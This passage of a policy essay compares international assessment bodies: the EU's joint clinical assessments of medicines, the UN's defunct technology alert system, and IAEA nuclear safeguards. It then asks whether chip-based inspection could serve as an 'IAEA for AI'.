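The network's main joint product so far is a book, *Technology Assessment in a Globalized World*, edited by Hennen, Hahn and colleagues (2023). It surveys assessment in twelve countries, discusses whether the UN's climate panel could serve as a model, and has chapters on biotechnology, AI and pandemics. Researchers from the Netherlands, India and an institute under China's science ministry wrote the biotechnology chapter together, which shows that scholars in a network can write jointly even when their governments would find it much harder to sign a common text. But the book is mostly about how global assessment might work, and no government has to respond to it.

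GlobalTA's organisers had already concluded that a country's political system mattered less for participation than whether it allowed free expression and open debate about technology. They also wanted assessments to take account of a country's wealth, its people's values and how centralised its science policy is. These conditions are sensible for a discussion about the social effects of technology, but an organiser who takes them all seriously will find it hard to reach a single answer.

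### Health agencies before the law

Health technology assessment developed alongside the parliamentary kind but has a narrower scope. Assessors judge whether a new drug, device or procedure works better than what patients get now and whether it is worth the price. This narrower focus made it easier to agree on methods. INAHTA, an international association of health assessment agencies, has 50 members from 31 countries, with about 2,100 staff in total.

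European agencies went further because they were duplicating each other's work. When a company launched a cancer drug, agencies in a dozen or more countries would read the same trials and each write a report. In 2006 they set up EUnetHTA, a voluntary network that worked through a series of EU-supported, fixed-term projects. The largest ran from 2016 to 2021 with a budget of roughly €20 million, mostly from the EU. The members wrote common guidelines and then joint reports on particular drugs and devices, which any national agency could use.

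Agencies could also ignore the joint reports, and often did. When the European Commission proposed a law in January 2018, it complained that national use of the joint work had remained low and that agencies were still duplicating one another's efforts. Reliable figures on reuse are hard to find, partly because "use" can mean different things. An agency that adopts a joint report as its own has used it, but an agency that writes a full report and then checks its list of trials against the joint one can also be said to have used it, though it saves much less work.

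Agencies had reasons to start again that were unrelated to the quality of the joint reports. National rules might prescribe a format, or require a comparison with a treatment that the joint report left out. A report that came out after the national deadline was no help. And because each project had an end date, agencies could not count on EUnetHTA still existing in five years.

The Commission's first draft would have required countries to use the joint reports and barred them from repeating the clinical assessment. Several national parliaments, including Germany's Bundestag and France's National Assembly, formally objected because the EU treaties leave the organisation of health care to the member states. Negotiations took almost four years. The resulting law, Regulation 2021/2282, requires countries to give joint reports "due consideration" but leaves them free to draw their own conclusions.

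The final duty is weaker than the one in the draft, but it has some practical force. A country must attach the joint report to its own assessment and, within 30 days of finishing that assessment, tell the other countries how it took the report into account. It may not ask the company again for data already submitted at EU level.

### How a joint clinical assessment is made

The regulation has applied since January 2025, starting with new cancer drugs and advanced therapies (treatments based on genes, cells or tissues). Drugs for rare diseases follow in 2028 and all other new medicines in 2030, according to OHE's *One Europe, one assessment*. The joint assessment covers only how well a treatment works and how safe it is, compared with the alternatives.

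The process begins when a company applies to the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, to sell a new medicine. While the regulator judges whether the benefits outweigh the risks, the health assessment agencies compare the medicine with the treatments patients already get. They work through a Coordination Group of national representatives, which picks an assessor from one country and a co-assessor from another. For the first completed assessment, of the drug tovorafenib for a brain tumour in children, the assessor was Ireland's National Centre for Pharmacoeconomics (NCPE) and the co-assessor was Germany's IQWiG, according to NCPE's *Major milestone under the EU HTA Regulation* (2026).

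The countries then settle the scope. Each one specifies which patients the assessment should cover, which existing treatment to use as the comparison, and which outcomes matter, such as survival or quality of life. The assessors merge these requests into a list of questions called PICOs (population, intervention, comparator and outcome). If French doctors treat a cancer with one drug and Polish doctors with another, the list will include both comparisons. The list for tovorafenib contained eight questions.

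The company must answer the whole list in a single dossier. The assessors check it and can demand whatever is missing. They also consult patients and clinicians, who must first declare their interests. The assessors then give the company a chance to correct factual errors in the draft. If the countries cannot settle a scientific disagreement, the report records the dissenting views and the reasons for them.

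EU implementing rules (EUR-Lex) tie the assessment to the regulator's timetable by requiring the Coordination Group to endorse the report no later than 30 days after the Commission authorises the medicine. The Commission then checks that everyone followed the procedure, but does not reopen the science. The tovorafenib report went through this stage fairly quickly. The group endorsed it on 30 April 2026, the procedural review ended on 19 May, and the report was published on 9 June, according to the European Commission's *Joint Clinical Assessment report on tovorafenib (Ojemda)* (2026).

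Each country then decides for itself how much the drug adds, whether its health service will pay for it and at what price. A rich country and a poor one can reasonably reach opposite decisions from the same report.

The staff who do the assessments stay in the national agencies, and the work is spread quite widely. By June 2026, 15 countries had served as assessor or co-assessor (Barbuto, 2026, *Update from the European Commission on the HTA Regulation*). The Commission provides a permanent centre, which EUnetHTA lacked. It runs the computer platform, checks experts for conflicts of interest and, as Barbuto explains elsewhere, funds the joint work from the EU's health programme.

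### Eighteen starts and six reports

The Coordination Group has started far fewer assessments than it forecast. It expected 17 assessments of cancer treatments and 8 of advanced therapies in 2025, according to Becaris Publishing. CEORL-HNS's *Health Technology Assessment* (2025) reported that the group expected to assess around 50 more medicines and about 5 medical devices in 2026. By 24 June 2026 it had started 18 assessments, all on medicines. One was complete, 14 were in progress and 3 had stopped early.

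In October, two heart-valve replacement systems became the first devices to enter the process, according to Redacción Médica's *La Comisión Europea estrena la evaluación clínica conjunta con dos dispositivos cardiovasculares* (2026). That brings the number of assessments started to at least 20, and the number by December is probably higher, since Barbuto expected a steep rise during the year. The number of finished reports is more certain, because Redacción Médica's *Europa guía su evaluación de tecnologías sanitarias* (2026) reported on 1 December that the sixth, on an ovarian cancer treatment, was out.

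The slow start may reflect a lack of applications rather than slow work by the agencies. The group cannot assess a medicine until a company applies to sell it, and the forecasts depended on how many companies would apply. But nobody yet knows whether the agencies could handle 50 assessments in a year, let alone every new medicine from 2030.

Two of the three early stops show what the assessors demand. Walker, in *Two discontinued JCAs reveal emerging evidence standards*, describes how Swedish and Norwegian assessors ended work on catequentinib, a drug for rare soft-tissue cancers, because the company had not shown that it had found all the relevant evidence or explained why it left studies out. French and Polish assessors stopped work on Tacquell, a melanoma therapy, over missing statistics and poorly documented methods. In both cases the company had already had a second request for the information.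 (The third assessment ended because the company withdrew its application to the regulator.)

According to Mark Orchard, a consultant whom Walker quotes, a company that shows that no evidence exists gets a published report with the gaps marked, while one that leaves the matter unclear may get no report. Failure also hurts the company because national agencies can then go back to asking for the missing data themselves, one country at a time.

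The first reports state openly how little they could establish. ISPOR's *HTA Policy Update* (2026) reports that only one of the eight questions about tovorafenib produced any comparison with another treatment, and the other seven went unanswered. The company had no control group for that comparison, so it compared its patients with patients from a different study, after giving more weight to those who resembled them. The weighted data carried about as much information as data from fewer than seven patients would, and the result was compatible with the drug being better, worse or no different.

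Lurbinectedin, a lung cancer drug, was much easier to assess because it raised only one question, which one randomised trial addressed directly. Tarlatamab, for the same disease, fell in between. It raised seven questions, and the company had direct evidence on three. For the other four it relied on indirect comparisons, and the assessors concluded that the data substantially violated the assumptions behind them.

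None of the three reports gives an overall judgement of how certain the evidence is, so each country has to make its own. ISPOR, a professional society for health economists, leaves open whether this is deliberate, but it appears to be. The regulation forbids value judgements and conclusions about how much a treatment adds overall, and Citeline's *HTA Regulation* describes official guidance that reports must be descriptive and must not interfere with national decisions. This is hardest on small agencies, which have the fewest people to work through seven unanswered questions and reach a yes-or-no decision. However, they start with the company's full dossier and an expert critique of it, which few of them could have produced alone.

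National agencies have begun using the EU's joint clinical assessments. NCPE's *First National Assessment of a drug with an EU Joint Clinical Assessment* (2026) reports that Ireland used the joint report on Itvisma, a gene therapy, in its own rapid review. The joint report was still unpublished at the time because the Commission had not finished its procedural check. Germany's G-BA, the committee that judges how much benefit new drugs add, has also taken a joint report into its national procedure, according to its *Europäische Nutzenbewertung von Arzneimitteln*.

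These cases are encouraging but limited as evidence, because Irish and German agencies wrote the first joint report together. A country relying on an assessment it had played no part in would be stronger evidence, particularly if it used the assessment to decide not to pay. Better evidence is due in January 2027, when member states must report to the Commission on how they have considered the joint work. The Commission must report on the whole regulation a year later.

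### The UN's warning system and what followed

The UN had broader ambitions than the Europeans but far fewer resources. After a 1979 conference in Vienna on science and technology for development, it set up the Advance Technology Alert System (ATAS) to warn developing countries about technologies that might disrupt their economies or offer them opportunities. The Centre for Science and Technology for Development, a small UN office in New York, ran the system. Its main product was a bulletin in which invited experts discussed one technology at a time.

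The first issue, in 1984, dealt with tissue culture, the technique of growing plants from cells in a laboratory. This was a good choice because a country that depends on one export crop would want to know early if companies abroad might learn to grow the valuable part of it in a tank. Later issues covered microelectronics and new materials.

In the early 1990s the UN reorganised its secretariat, closed the centre and moved its work to the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) in Geneva. UNCTAD published a few more volumes before the series ended. There is little record of what governments did with the warnings, so it would be unfair to say that ATAS gave bad advice or that nobody listened. The reasons nobody fought to keep it are clearer. ATAS was more a publication than a network. Few of the countries it served had an assessment office that could take a bulletin on microelectronics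 and work out what it meant for local factories, and no government had to reply to a warning or explain why it had ignored one.

Later proposals made less progress. ETC Group, a campaign organisation critical of new technologies, called for a treaty on evaluating them and an international body to do the work, but governments never opened negotiations. At the 2012 Rio summit, governments agreed that more capacity for technology assessment was needed, both nationally and internationally, but created no institution to provide it. Ladikas's case for globalTA appeared in a discussion series linked to the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development, whose secretariat is UNCTAD.

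More recently, UNCTAD has helped Seychelles, South Africa and Zambia carry out their own technology assessments in farming and energy. This is more modest than a global alert system, but it partly fixes what was wrong with ATAS, because a country has to be able to assess a technology itself before it can make much use of anyone else's assessment.

### Does legal duty explain the difference?

| Arrangement | Duty to use joint work | Facts kept apart from value judgements | Outcome |
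|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS, from the 1980s | None | Not systematically | Ended in the 1990s |
| EPTA, since 1990 | None | Left to each office | Still growing; little sign that parliaments rely on joint findings |
| EUnetHTA, from 2006 | None | Largely | Joint reports written, national use low |
| PACITA, 2011 to 2015 | None | Varied by project | Ended with its grant |
| GlobalTA, since 2019 | None | Values are part of the subject | Active, mainly in research |
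| EU health regulation, applied since 2025 | Must consider, may disagree | Required by law | Six reports by December 2026, first national uses |

The proposed explanation fails if "lasts" means that the network survives. EPTA has lasted 36 years without imposing obligations on its members, and it has outlived the US office that inspired them. INAHTA is also voluntary. Members have little reason to leave a network that costs little and requires nothing of them, and they evidently find the meetings useful.

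The explanation accounts better for whether members use the joint work. EUnetHTA is the most informative case because many of the same agencies later worked under the regulation. Under EUnetHTA they already had a narrow factual question, shared guidelines and joint reports, but national use was still low, so keeping facts apart from values was not enough. The January 2027 reports may show whether the legal duty changes that.

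No case in the table has a legal duty without the separation. The closest is the Commission's 2018 draft, which would have bound countries far more tightly to the joint clinical findings. National parliaments resisted it even though countries would have kept control of prices. They accepted a duty only once the reports contained no verdict and countries only had to consider them. This suggests that the two conditions are not really independent, because governments will agree to take a foreign assessment seriously if it leaves the decision to them.

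The separation is also incomplete. Even the seemingly technical choice of a comparison treatment depends on what each country's doctors do now, which depends partly on what the country has been willing to pay for. The joint process deals with this by including every country's question in the scope. This works for eight questions, but it would work badly for a parliamentary study of care robots, where each country would have a different idea of what counts as a benefit.

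The regulation also replaced short-term grants with lasting EU support, tied each report to the date of the drug's approval, and put a heavy obligation on companies to submit one complete dossier that all the countries can use. Any of these changes might account for more of the improvement than the states' fairly light duty to consider the report, and six finished reports are too few to separate their effects. The arrangement also sits inside the EU, which already had courts, a budget and a common drug regulator. Governments beyond the EU have accepted a comparable duty for chemical safety tests, so such a duty is possible elsewhere, but it is rare.

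AI institutes could copy some of this without waiting for a treaty. They could collect every member's questions before a test begins, let one institute lead and a second check the work, and publish how often a model completed a cyberattack, leaving each government to decide whether the company should release the model. The dossier would be much harder to copy. A drug company prepares one because it wants to sell to health services that will ask for the evidence anyway, whereas the British AI institute still depends on developers choosing to give it access to their models.

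## Getting access to what is assessed: how the IAEA does it and whether AI allows the same

Drug companies give regulators their data because they want to sell their drugs. Countries agreed to open their nuclear plants to foreign inspectors for a different reason. In the 1950s, a government could get help with reactors and fuel if it let outsiders check how it used them. The IAEA grew out of that exchange, and its inspectors now have a legal right to enter nuclear sites in most of the world. Britain's AI institute has no legal right to inspect AI companies, even those in Britain.

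### Help in return for inspection

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA to the United Nations in December 1953, after the Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan, an American scheme for international control of dangerous nuclear work. The agency's statute came into force in 1957 and charged it with promoting peaceful nuclear energy and limiting military use (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

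At first, the IAEA could inspect only material and equipment that it had supplied itself, or that was transferred between countries that asked it to inspect. Most countries bought their reactors directly from the United States or another supplier, so inspectors had little to do in the early years.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) changed this in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and agreed to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. Those five accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. Of the 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards in 2024, 182 had comprehensive agreements of the kind the NPT requires.

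A Board of Governors from 35 countries supervises the agency. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms, taking regional balance into account. The Board chooses the director general by a two-thirds majority. If the Board decides that a country has broken its agreement, it can report the case to the UN Security Council, but it cannot impose a significant penalty itself.

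The IAEA has roughly 2,500 staff and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year. Safeguards take more than a third of that, perhaps €150 million. This is a small sum for inspecting most of the world, given that Britain alone initially committed £100 million to its AI institute.

### States keep the books

The agency can manage on this budget because others do most of the counting. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) explains that IAEA safeguards depend on a state's declaration, which in turn depends on a domestic system for tracking nuclear material. Plant operators take the measurements, and the national authority compiles them.

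The inspectors learned how to do this partly from commercial auditors. In 1969 they made their first visit to a reprocessing plant, which chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. The plant was at West Valley, New York, and the United States had volunteered some fuel for the trial. Electricity companies were already sending agents there to check that the companies got back all the plutonium in their fuel. Like those agents, the IAEA inspectors mostly watched the staff take measurements and copied down readings from the plant's own instruments. The companies' agents later began sending samples to independent laboratories, and the IAEA eventually did the same.

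Western Europe also has regional inspectors. They belong to the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which six countries founded in 1957. They work for the European Commission, and European law allows them to enter nuclear plants in any member state. Under an agreement signed in 1973, the IAEA uses Euratom's work, and the two inspectorates share visits and equipment, but the IAEA draws its own conclusions. Argentina and Brazil have a joint agency with a similar role. When the IAEA (2014) revised how it plans inspections for each state, it committed to consulting both national and regional authorities.

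The IAEA is therefore a central agency with a network around it, unlike associations such as EPTA, which have no central agency. National and regional offices supply the figures, and the IAEA judges whether they are credible.

### From a declaration to the Security Council

A state first declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it, and then reports changes. It also submits the design of each new plant. States could once wait until about six months before a plant opened to submit its design. By then the plant was already built, and inspectors had to fit their equipment around it. In 1992 the Board asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decide to build it.

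The next step is accounting. The material present at the start of a period, plus what came in and minus what went out, should equal what is there at the end. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for", which may be theft, waste stuck in a pipe or a bad measurement. Inspectors compare the operator's books with their own measurements.

With seals and cameras, inspectors don't have to measure everything again at each visit. If an inspector weighs a container and seals it, and the seal is intact six months later, inspectors can still rely on the earlier weight. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

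Inspectors also carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025 and brought back nearly 1,000 samples. In environmental sampling, they wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to the agency's laboratory or a partner laboratory, where analysts look for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. An operator who says a plant makes only reactor fuel would struggle to explain a particle of highly enriched uranium there, and such particles are difficult to clean away before an inspection. The agency also bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025.

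When staff cannot resolve a discrepancy, the director general reports it to the Board, which votes on whether the state has complied. The Board may then refer the case to the Security Council. Only the Council can order sanctions or authorise force, and any of its five permanent members, which are also the recognised nuclear powers, can veto either.

A warning that nuclear material is missing is useful only if it comes before the material can be made into a bomb, so the IAEA sets goals for how quickly it should detect a loss. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives these as one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for similar material still inside used fuel, and one year for low-enriched or natural uranium. The agency may relax these goals for states that have passed a broader review.

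### Ten bombs inside the measurement error

The unit for these goals is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make one nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains the chain reaction) for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium. The uranium figures go back at least to the agency's first glossary, published in 1980, according to *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025).

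When safeguards experts first worked through the problem, the international standard for measurement uncertainty at reprocessing plants was 1%. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. An operator could lose enough plutonium for several bombs without the annual accounts looking odd.

A loss must be much larger than the 80 kg uncertainty for inspectors to detect it reliably. Inspectors do not want to accuse a country because of random error, so suppose they accept a false alarm in one year out of twenty. They must then set the alarm at 1.645 times the uncertainty, or about 132 kg. But a real loss of exactly 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, since the error is as likely to hide some of the loss as to exaggerate it. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, it must exceed the alarm level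 by another 1.645 times the uncertainty, which brings it to 3.29 × 80, or about 263 kg (33 significant quantities).

The plant in this example is similar to Rokkasho, in northern Japan, which has a design output of eight tonnes of plutonium a year, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building irresistible terrorist target, experts say* (2014). Lyman reports that Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did this calculation for Rokkasho in 1990, using a slightly lower throughput, and got 246 kg.

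Taking stock more often helps, but not enough. With monthly accounts, the example plant handles 667 kg per period, and the same formula gives 22 kg, which is still nearly three significant quantities. A thief could also take a little each month. *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory*, by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, says that the amount missing in any one year may be below 8 kg, but the total over several years may be well above it.

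The 8 kg figure may be too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues for cutting the plutonium and highly enriched uranium values by a factor of about eight, because a competent designer needs much less material. The Center for Public Integrity estimates that eight tonnes would make 2,600 weapons, or about 3 kg each.

A discrepancy on this scale occurred at a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, where plutonium powder stuck to the equipment and 69 kg was unaccounted for by 1994. The operator at first refused to cut open its sealed workstations so that inspectors could measure what was inside. It agreed after a campaign group publicised the gap, then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and in 1996 announced that the shortfall was below 10 kg. As far as anyone knows, no plutonium was stolen, but for years the IAEA could not have shown that.

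Euratom was also embarrassed at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant. In 2001, Euratom's officials and the plant's operator told an IAEA symposium that near-real-time accounting was working there. A pipe later leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, almost 24 significant quantities, onto the floor of a sealed part of the plant. The accounts showed no clear sign of the leak for eight months, but they still revealed it before the plant's safety instruments did, several of which were broken. Lyman thinks Euratom was "asleep at the wheel", which seems fair because it had the plant's data all along.

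Accounting alone is therefore not enough at a large plant. Seals, cameras and tank monitors help because plutonium has to leave by some route, and inspectors can watch the routes without weighing everything to a tenth of a percent. At a small German plant in the 1970s and 1980s, inspectors followed paper charts from 25 tanks. The operator could have faked one chart, but faking them all consistently would have taken a great deal of work.

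### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

The IAEA uses all of these methods to monitor what a state has declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors with a mandate from the Security Council uncovered a large secret programme in Iraq to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, where IAEA inspectors had regularly checked the declared material and found it in order.

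*Nonproliferation, Safeguards, and Export Controls*, a set of course slides, traces this problem to the standard agreement of the early 1970s. Countries expected nuclear energy to be vital to their economies and feared that inspectors would get in the way or help foreign competitors. So they limited the agency to the minimum information it needed and mostly to a few "strategic points" in each plant. The slides add that inspectors got used to asking few questions, but call this an over-generalisation.

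It took six years to fix this problem, until the Board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. Under this supplementary agreement, a state declares much more, including uranium mines, related research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can also visit places outside the declared plants, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples. This lets the agency try to judge whether a country is hiding anything, as well as whether all its declared material is present.

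But each country decides whether to accept the protocol, and 45 of the 182 with comprehensive agreements had not done so in 2024. According to a 2026 statement by the European Union, the agency had concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states, but it was still evaluating 63 others even though they had both agreements in force. Lyman notes that even the agency's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not guarantee finding every secret site.

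North Korea exposed a different weakness, which is that the IAEA cannot force a state to admit inspectors. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single batch. Samples suggested that it had separated several batches over several years, so the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused. The IAEA's Board reported the country to the Security Council in 1993, and the Council asked it to comply but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme for eight years. Then North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced that it was leaving the NPT, and in 2006 tested a bomb. Inspectors returned for a time but have had no access since 2009. *Safeguards in 2025* lists staying ready to return, if asked, among the IAEA's priorities.

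The inspectors missed Iraq's programme but caught North Korea's false declaration almost at once. More cameras would not have helped with North Korea, because other governments already knew what the inspectors knew and could not agree on a remedy that worked.

### Iran since June 2025

The agency has faced both problems in Iran, and since 2025 it has also lost access to the most important sites. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, before inspectors found it. Years of sanctions led to a 2015 agreement under which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive monitoring. The IAEA reported that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran then gradually stopped observing the limits.

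By mid-2025 Iran had more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium, and Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the agency's Board that he could not give an assurance that the programme was peaceful. Most of the uranium was enriched to 60%, and 400 kg at that level contains about 240 kg of uranium-235, or nearly ten of what the IAEA calls "significant quantities". The Board had asked for a full assessment of Iran's past activities and cooperation, which the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) provided. On 12 June the Board voted, by 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards agreement.

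Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined in. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material.

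The attacks completely halted inspections, Grossi told the Board in September 2025 (IAEA, 2025). Iran had also passed a law putting conditions on cooperation, which the US government objected to in its *U.S. Statement* of September 2025. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, and by November inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites, according to another IAEA statement (2025). By then the old UN sanctions resolutions had come back into force.

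A second war began on 28 February 2026, and further strikes hit nuclear facilities. In June the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspections have barely resumed. The only ones in the quarter before the November Board meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Nobody outside Iran has verified the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half.

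The IAEA and Iran disagree about who is to blame for the lack of access. Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency replied in November that this blamed the victim (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). On 29 November the head of Iran's nuclear organisation repeated that inspectors could not return to the bombed sites until the IAEA condemned the attacks (Rahman, *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, 2026).

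Grossi is right about the law, since the safeguards agreement contains no exception for bombed sites. But Iran's argument will interest other governments, because an enemy may be able to use the same declarations that inspectors use to locate sites. Nothing suggests that declaring the Isfahan plant caused the attack, but the two events were a day apart, and a government with something valuable to declare may now hesitate. Because of the lost time, inspectors could not rely on the old seals and records even if they returned tomorrow. They would have to find and measure the uranium again, and some of it may be under rubble.

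### Nuclear safety works by invitation

The IAEA has much weaker powers over nuclear plant safety. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments negotiated the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Each member reports on its own plants every three years, and the others ask questions. The agency sends expert teams to review individual plants, but only at a government's request, and the operator can reject their advice. Plant operators also review one another through their own association, WANO.

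After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Yukiya Amano, who then led the IAEA, proposed that international teams review one reactor in ten, chosen at random, but member states kept the reviews voluntary.

Governments insist on checking whether other countries divert plutonium partly because diversion is deliberate and threatens them. An unsafe reactor first endangers the people living near it, and their government usually believes that its own regulator is managing the risk. Governments have repeatedly chosen to leave safety to national regulators, although this leaves a gap because fallout also crosses borders.

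AI institutes today mostly depend on the developer's consent to test models, so their testing looks much more like an IAEA safety review than like IAEA safeguards. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" because they want dangerous models tested before release are therefore taking as their model an agency whose work on accidents is mostly advisory.

### Objections to an inspectorate for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss the IAEA as a model, and most of those also stress how badly it fits AI. The usual complaints, some stronger than others, are that software is intangible, that private companies build it, that it changes too fast, that governments disagree about the danger, and that the IAEA has struggled to enforce its own rules.

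Private ownership need not keep inspectors out of AI companies. The nuclear reprocessing plant at West Valley was commercial, and a company runs the one at Rokkasho. A state signs the agreement and passes a law requiring the company to admit inspectors, and it could do the same with an AI developer. Access depends on whether the state is willing, and a government that regards its AI companies as a national asset may well be unwilling.

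The alarm that followed Hiroshima, which several of the works contrast with today's disagreement about AI, did not produce an inspectorate. The Baruch Plan failed, the IAEA was founded twelve years after the bombing, and the NPT took effect thirteen years after that. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. If so, governments could agree to AI inspections without sharing a view of how dangerous AI is, provided the leading powers all want to prevent some particular outcome. It isn't obvious that they do yet.

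Not all of the IAEA's failures count against inspection. The agency missed Iraq's secret programme and then got better tools. It detected North Korea's false declaration but could do nothing about it. An AI agency would have the same trouble with a powerful state that refused to cooperate, so inspectors can't be expected to stop a determined government. Judged as a way to give warning, inspection has a respectable record. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or more countries would have nuclear weapons within a decade or so, and nine have them now. Alliances and the expense of nuclear weapons also helped keep the number down, though nobody can say by how much.

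Speed is a more serious problem. The IAEA took forty years to get from its statute to the Additional Protocol. The material it tracked did not change in that time, and a kilogram of plutonium is exactly as dangerous now as it was in 1957.

Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that nuclear history provides a vocabulary for strategic problems and warnings about what will fail, and that it makes bold proposals respectable enough to discuss, even if the two technologies are not alike. That is true, and it is a good reason to keep reading nuclear history. But it is a low standard, because an analogy could meet it even if every institution modelled on it collapsed.

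### Inspecting chips instead of software

The objection that AI is intangible has drawn the most work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* accepts much of this objection, because existing techniques for examining a model's internals are not good enough to prove anything about it to a suspicious outsider. The board focuses instead on computing power, because frontier models need huge amounts of it and it comes from physical chips in large buildings. Inspectors can count the chips and measure their speed, and governments can withhold them. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

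The board's brief and Belfield's proposals together contain a counterpart for most of the steps in nuclear safeguards.

| Safeguards step | In nuclear plants | Possible counterpart for AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | State reports material and plant designs | Developer gives notice of a large training run, and the computing provider confirms it before granting access |
| Accounting | Inspectors check the books against measurements | Registry of numbered chips, with a record of each change of hands |
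| Seals and cameras | Devices watch material between visits | Tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the links between chips |
| Inspection | Visits to declared plants, and elsewhere under the Additional Protocol | Data centre audits, with random checks for missing or altered chips |
| Environmental sampling | Particles reveal undeclared work | No close equivalent; whistleblowers may help |
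| Finding and referral | Board vote, then the Security Council | No such body exists |

Chips are easier to track than plutonium in one respect. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so a registry has no 1% measurement error that could hide a missing chip. For the same reason, nuclear inspectors can track whole fuel rods much more easily than powders and liquids.

It is harder to establish what the chips are doing. An intact seal on a container of plutonium shows that the plutonium has not been put in a bomb, but a data centre can switch from a permitted program to a forbidden one without anybody moving a chip. Power meters and link monitors would show how hard the chips are working and how much they communicate, but not what they are computing. The board also describes more ambitious designs, in which the chip itself would attest to what it has computed. Experts disagree sharply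 about these designs. Optimists expect a system in production within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible to build one robust enough for rival states.

Chip smuggling is a known problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and similar chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At around $30,000 each, that is a little over 5,000 chips. One possible AI equivalent of a significant quantity is the number of chips that could complete 10²⁶ calculations, Belfield's threshold for a very large training run, in three months. An H100-class chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, so a significant quantity would be roughly 32,000 chips, about six times what the network smuggled.

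This significant quantity would shrink as training became more efficient. At the tenfold gain every two years that Ho and colleagues cited, 3,200 chips would do the same job two years later, and the smugglers' haul would be more than one and a half significant quantities instead of a seemingly tolerable sixth of one. To keep up, inspectors would have to track ever smaller groups of chips, a problem the IAEA has never faced.

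Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can copy them. Gomes points out that people now run smaller models on ordinary computers, and Hatz reports that even leading advocates of controlling computing hardware see no nuclear parallel to this. Chip inspections could help governments learn who is training the next frontier model, but they would do very little about models already on the Internet, and a developer might evade them by renting computers in a country outside the agreement.

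### Who would have to let inspectors in

NPT safeguards apply mainly to countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency that exempted the leading AI powers in the same way would leave out roughly nine-tenths of what it was supposed to inspect. Gomes cites data from the research group Epoch AI that put about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China.

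Concentration still helps, because an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the machines. But the IAEA got its access largely because non-nuclear states wanted something that others could supply. China wants advanced chips, and the United States could in principle offer them in exchange for inspections. It is much less clear what anyone could offer the United States, other than the right to inspect China.

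Supporters of an AI agency answer that it could start small, as the IAEA did. The IAEA's inspectors began with the few items the agency had supplied, and in 1969 they were still copying numbers from a plant's own dials. They got access to all of a country's declared material through the NPT, and to other places after the 1991 Gulf War. Belfield expects AI institutions to grow in the same way, over years or decades. This is a fair reading of the history, but the IAEA's later powers depended on a treaty that both superpowers wanted and then a war that revealed what inspectors had missed in Iraq, not just on its good early work.

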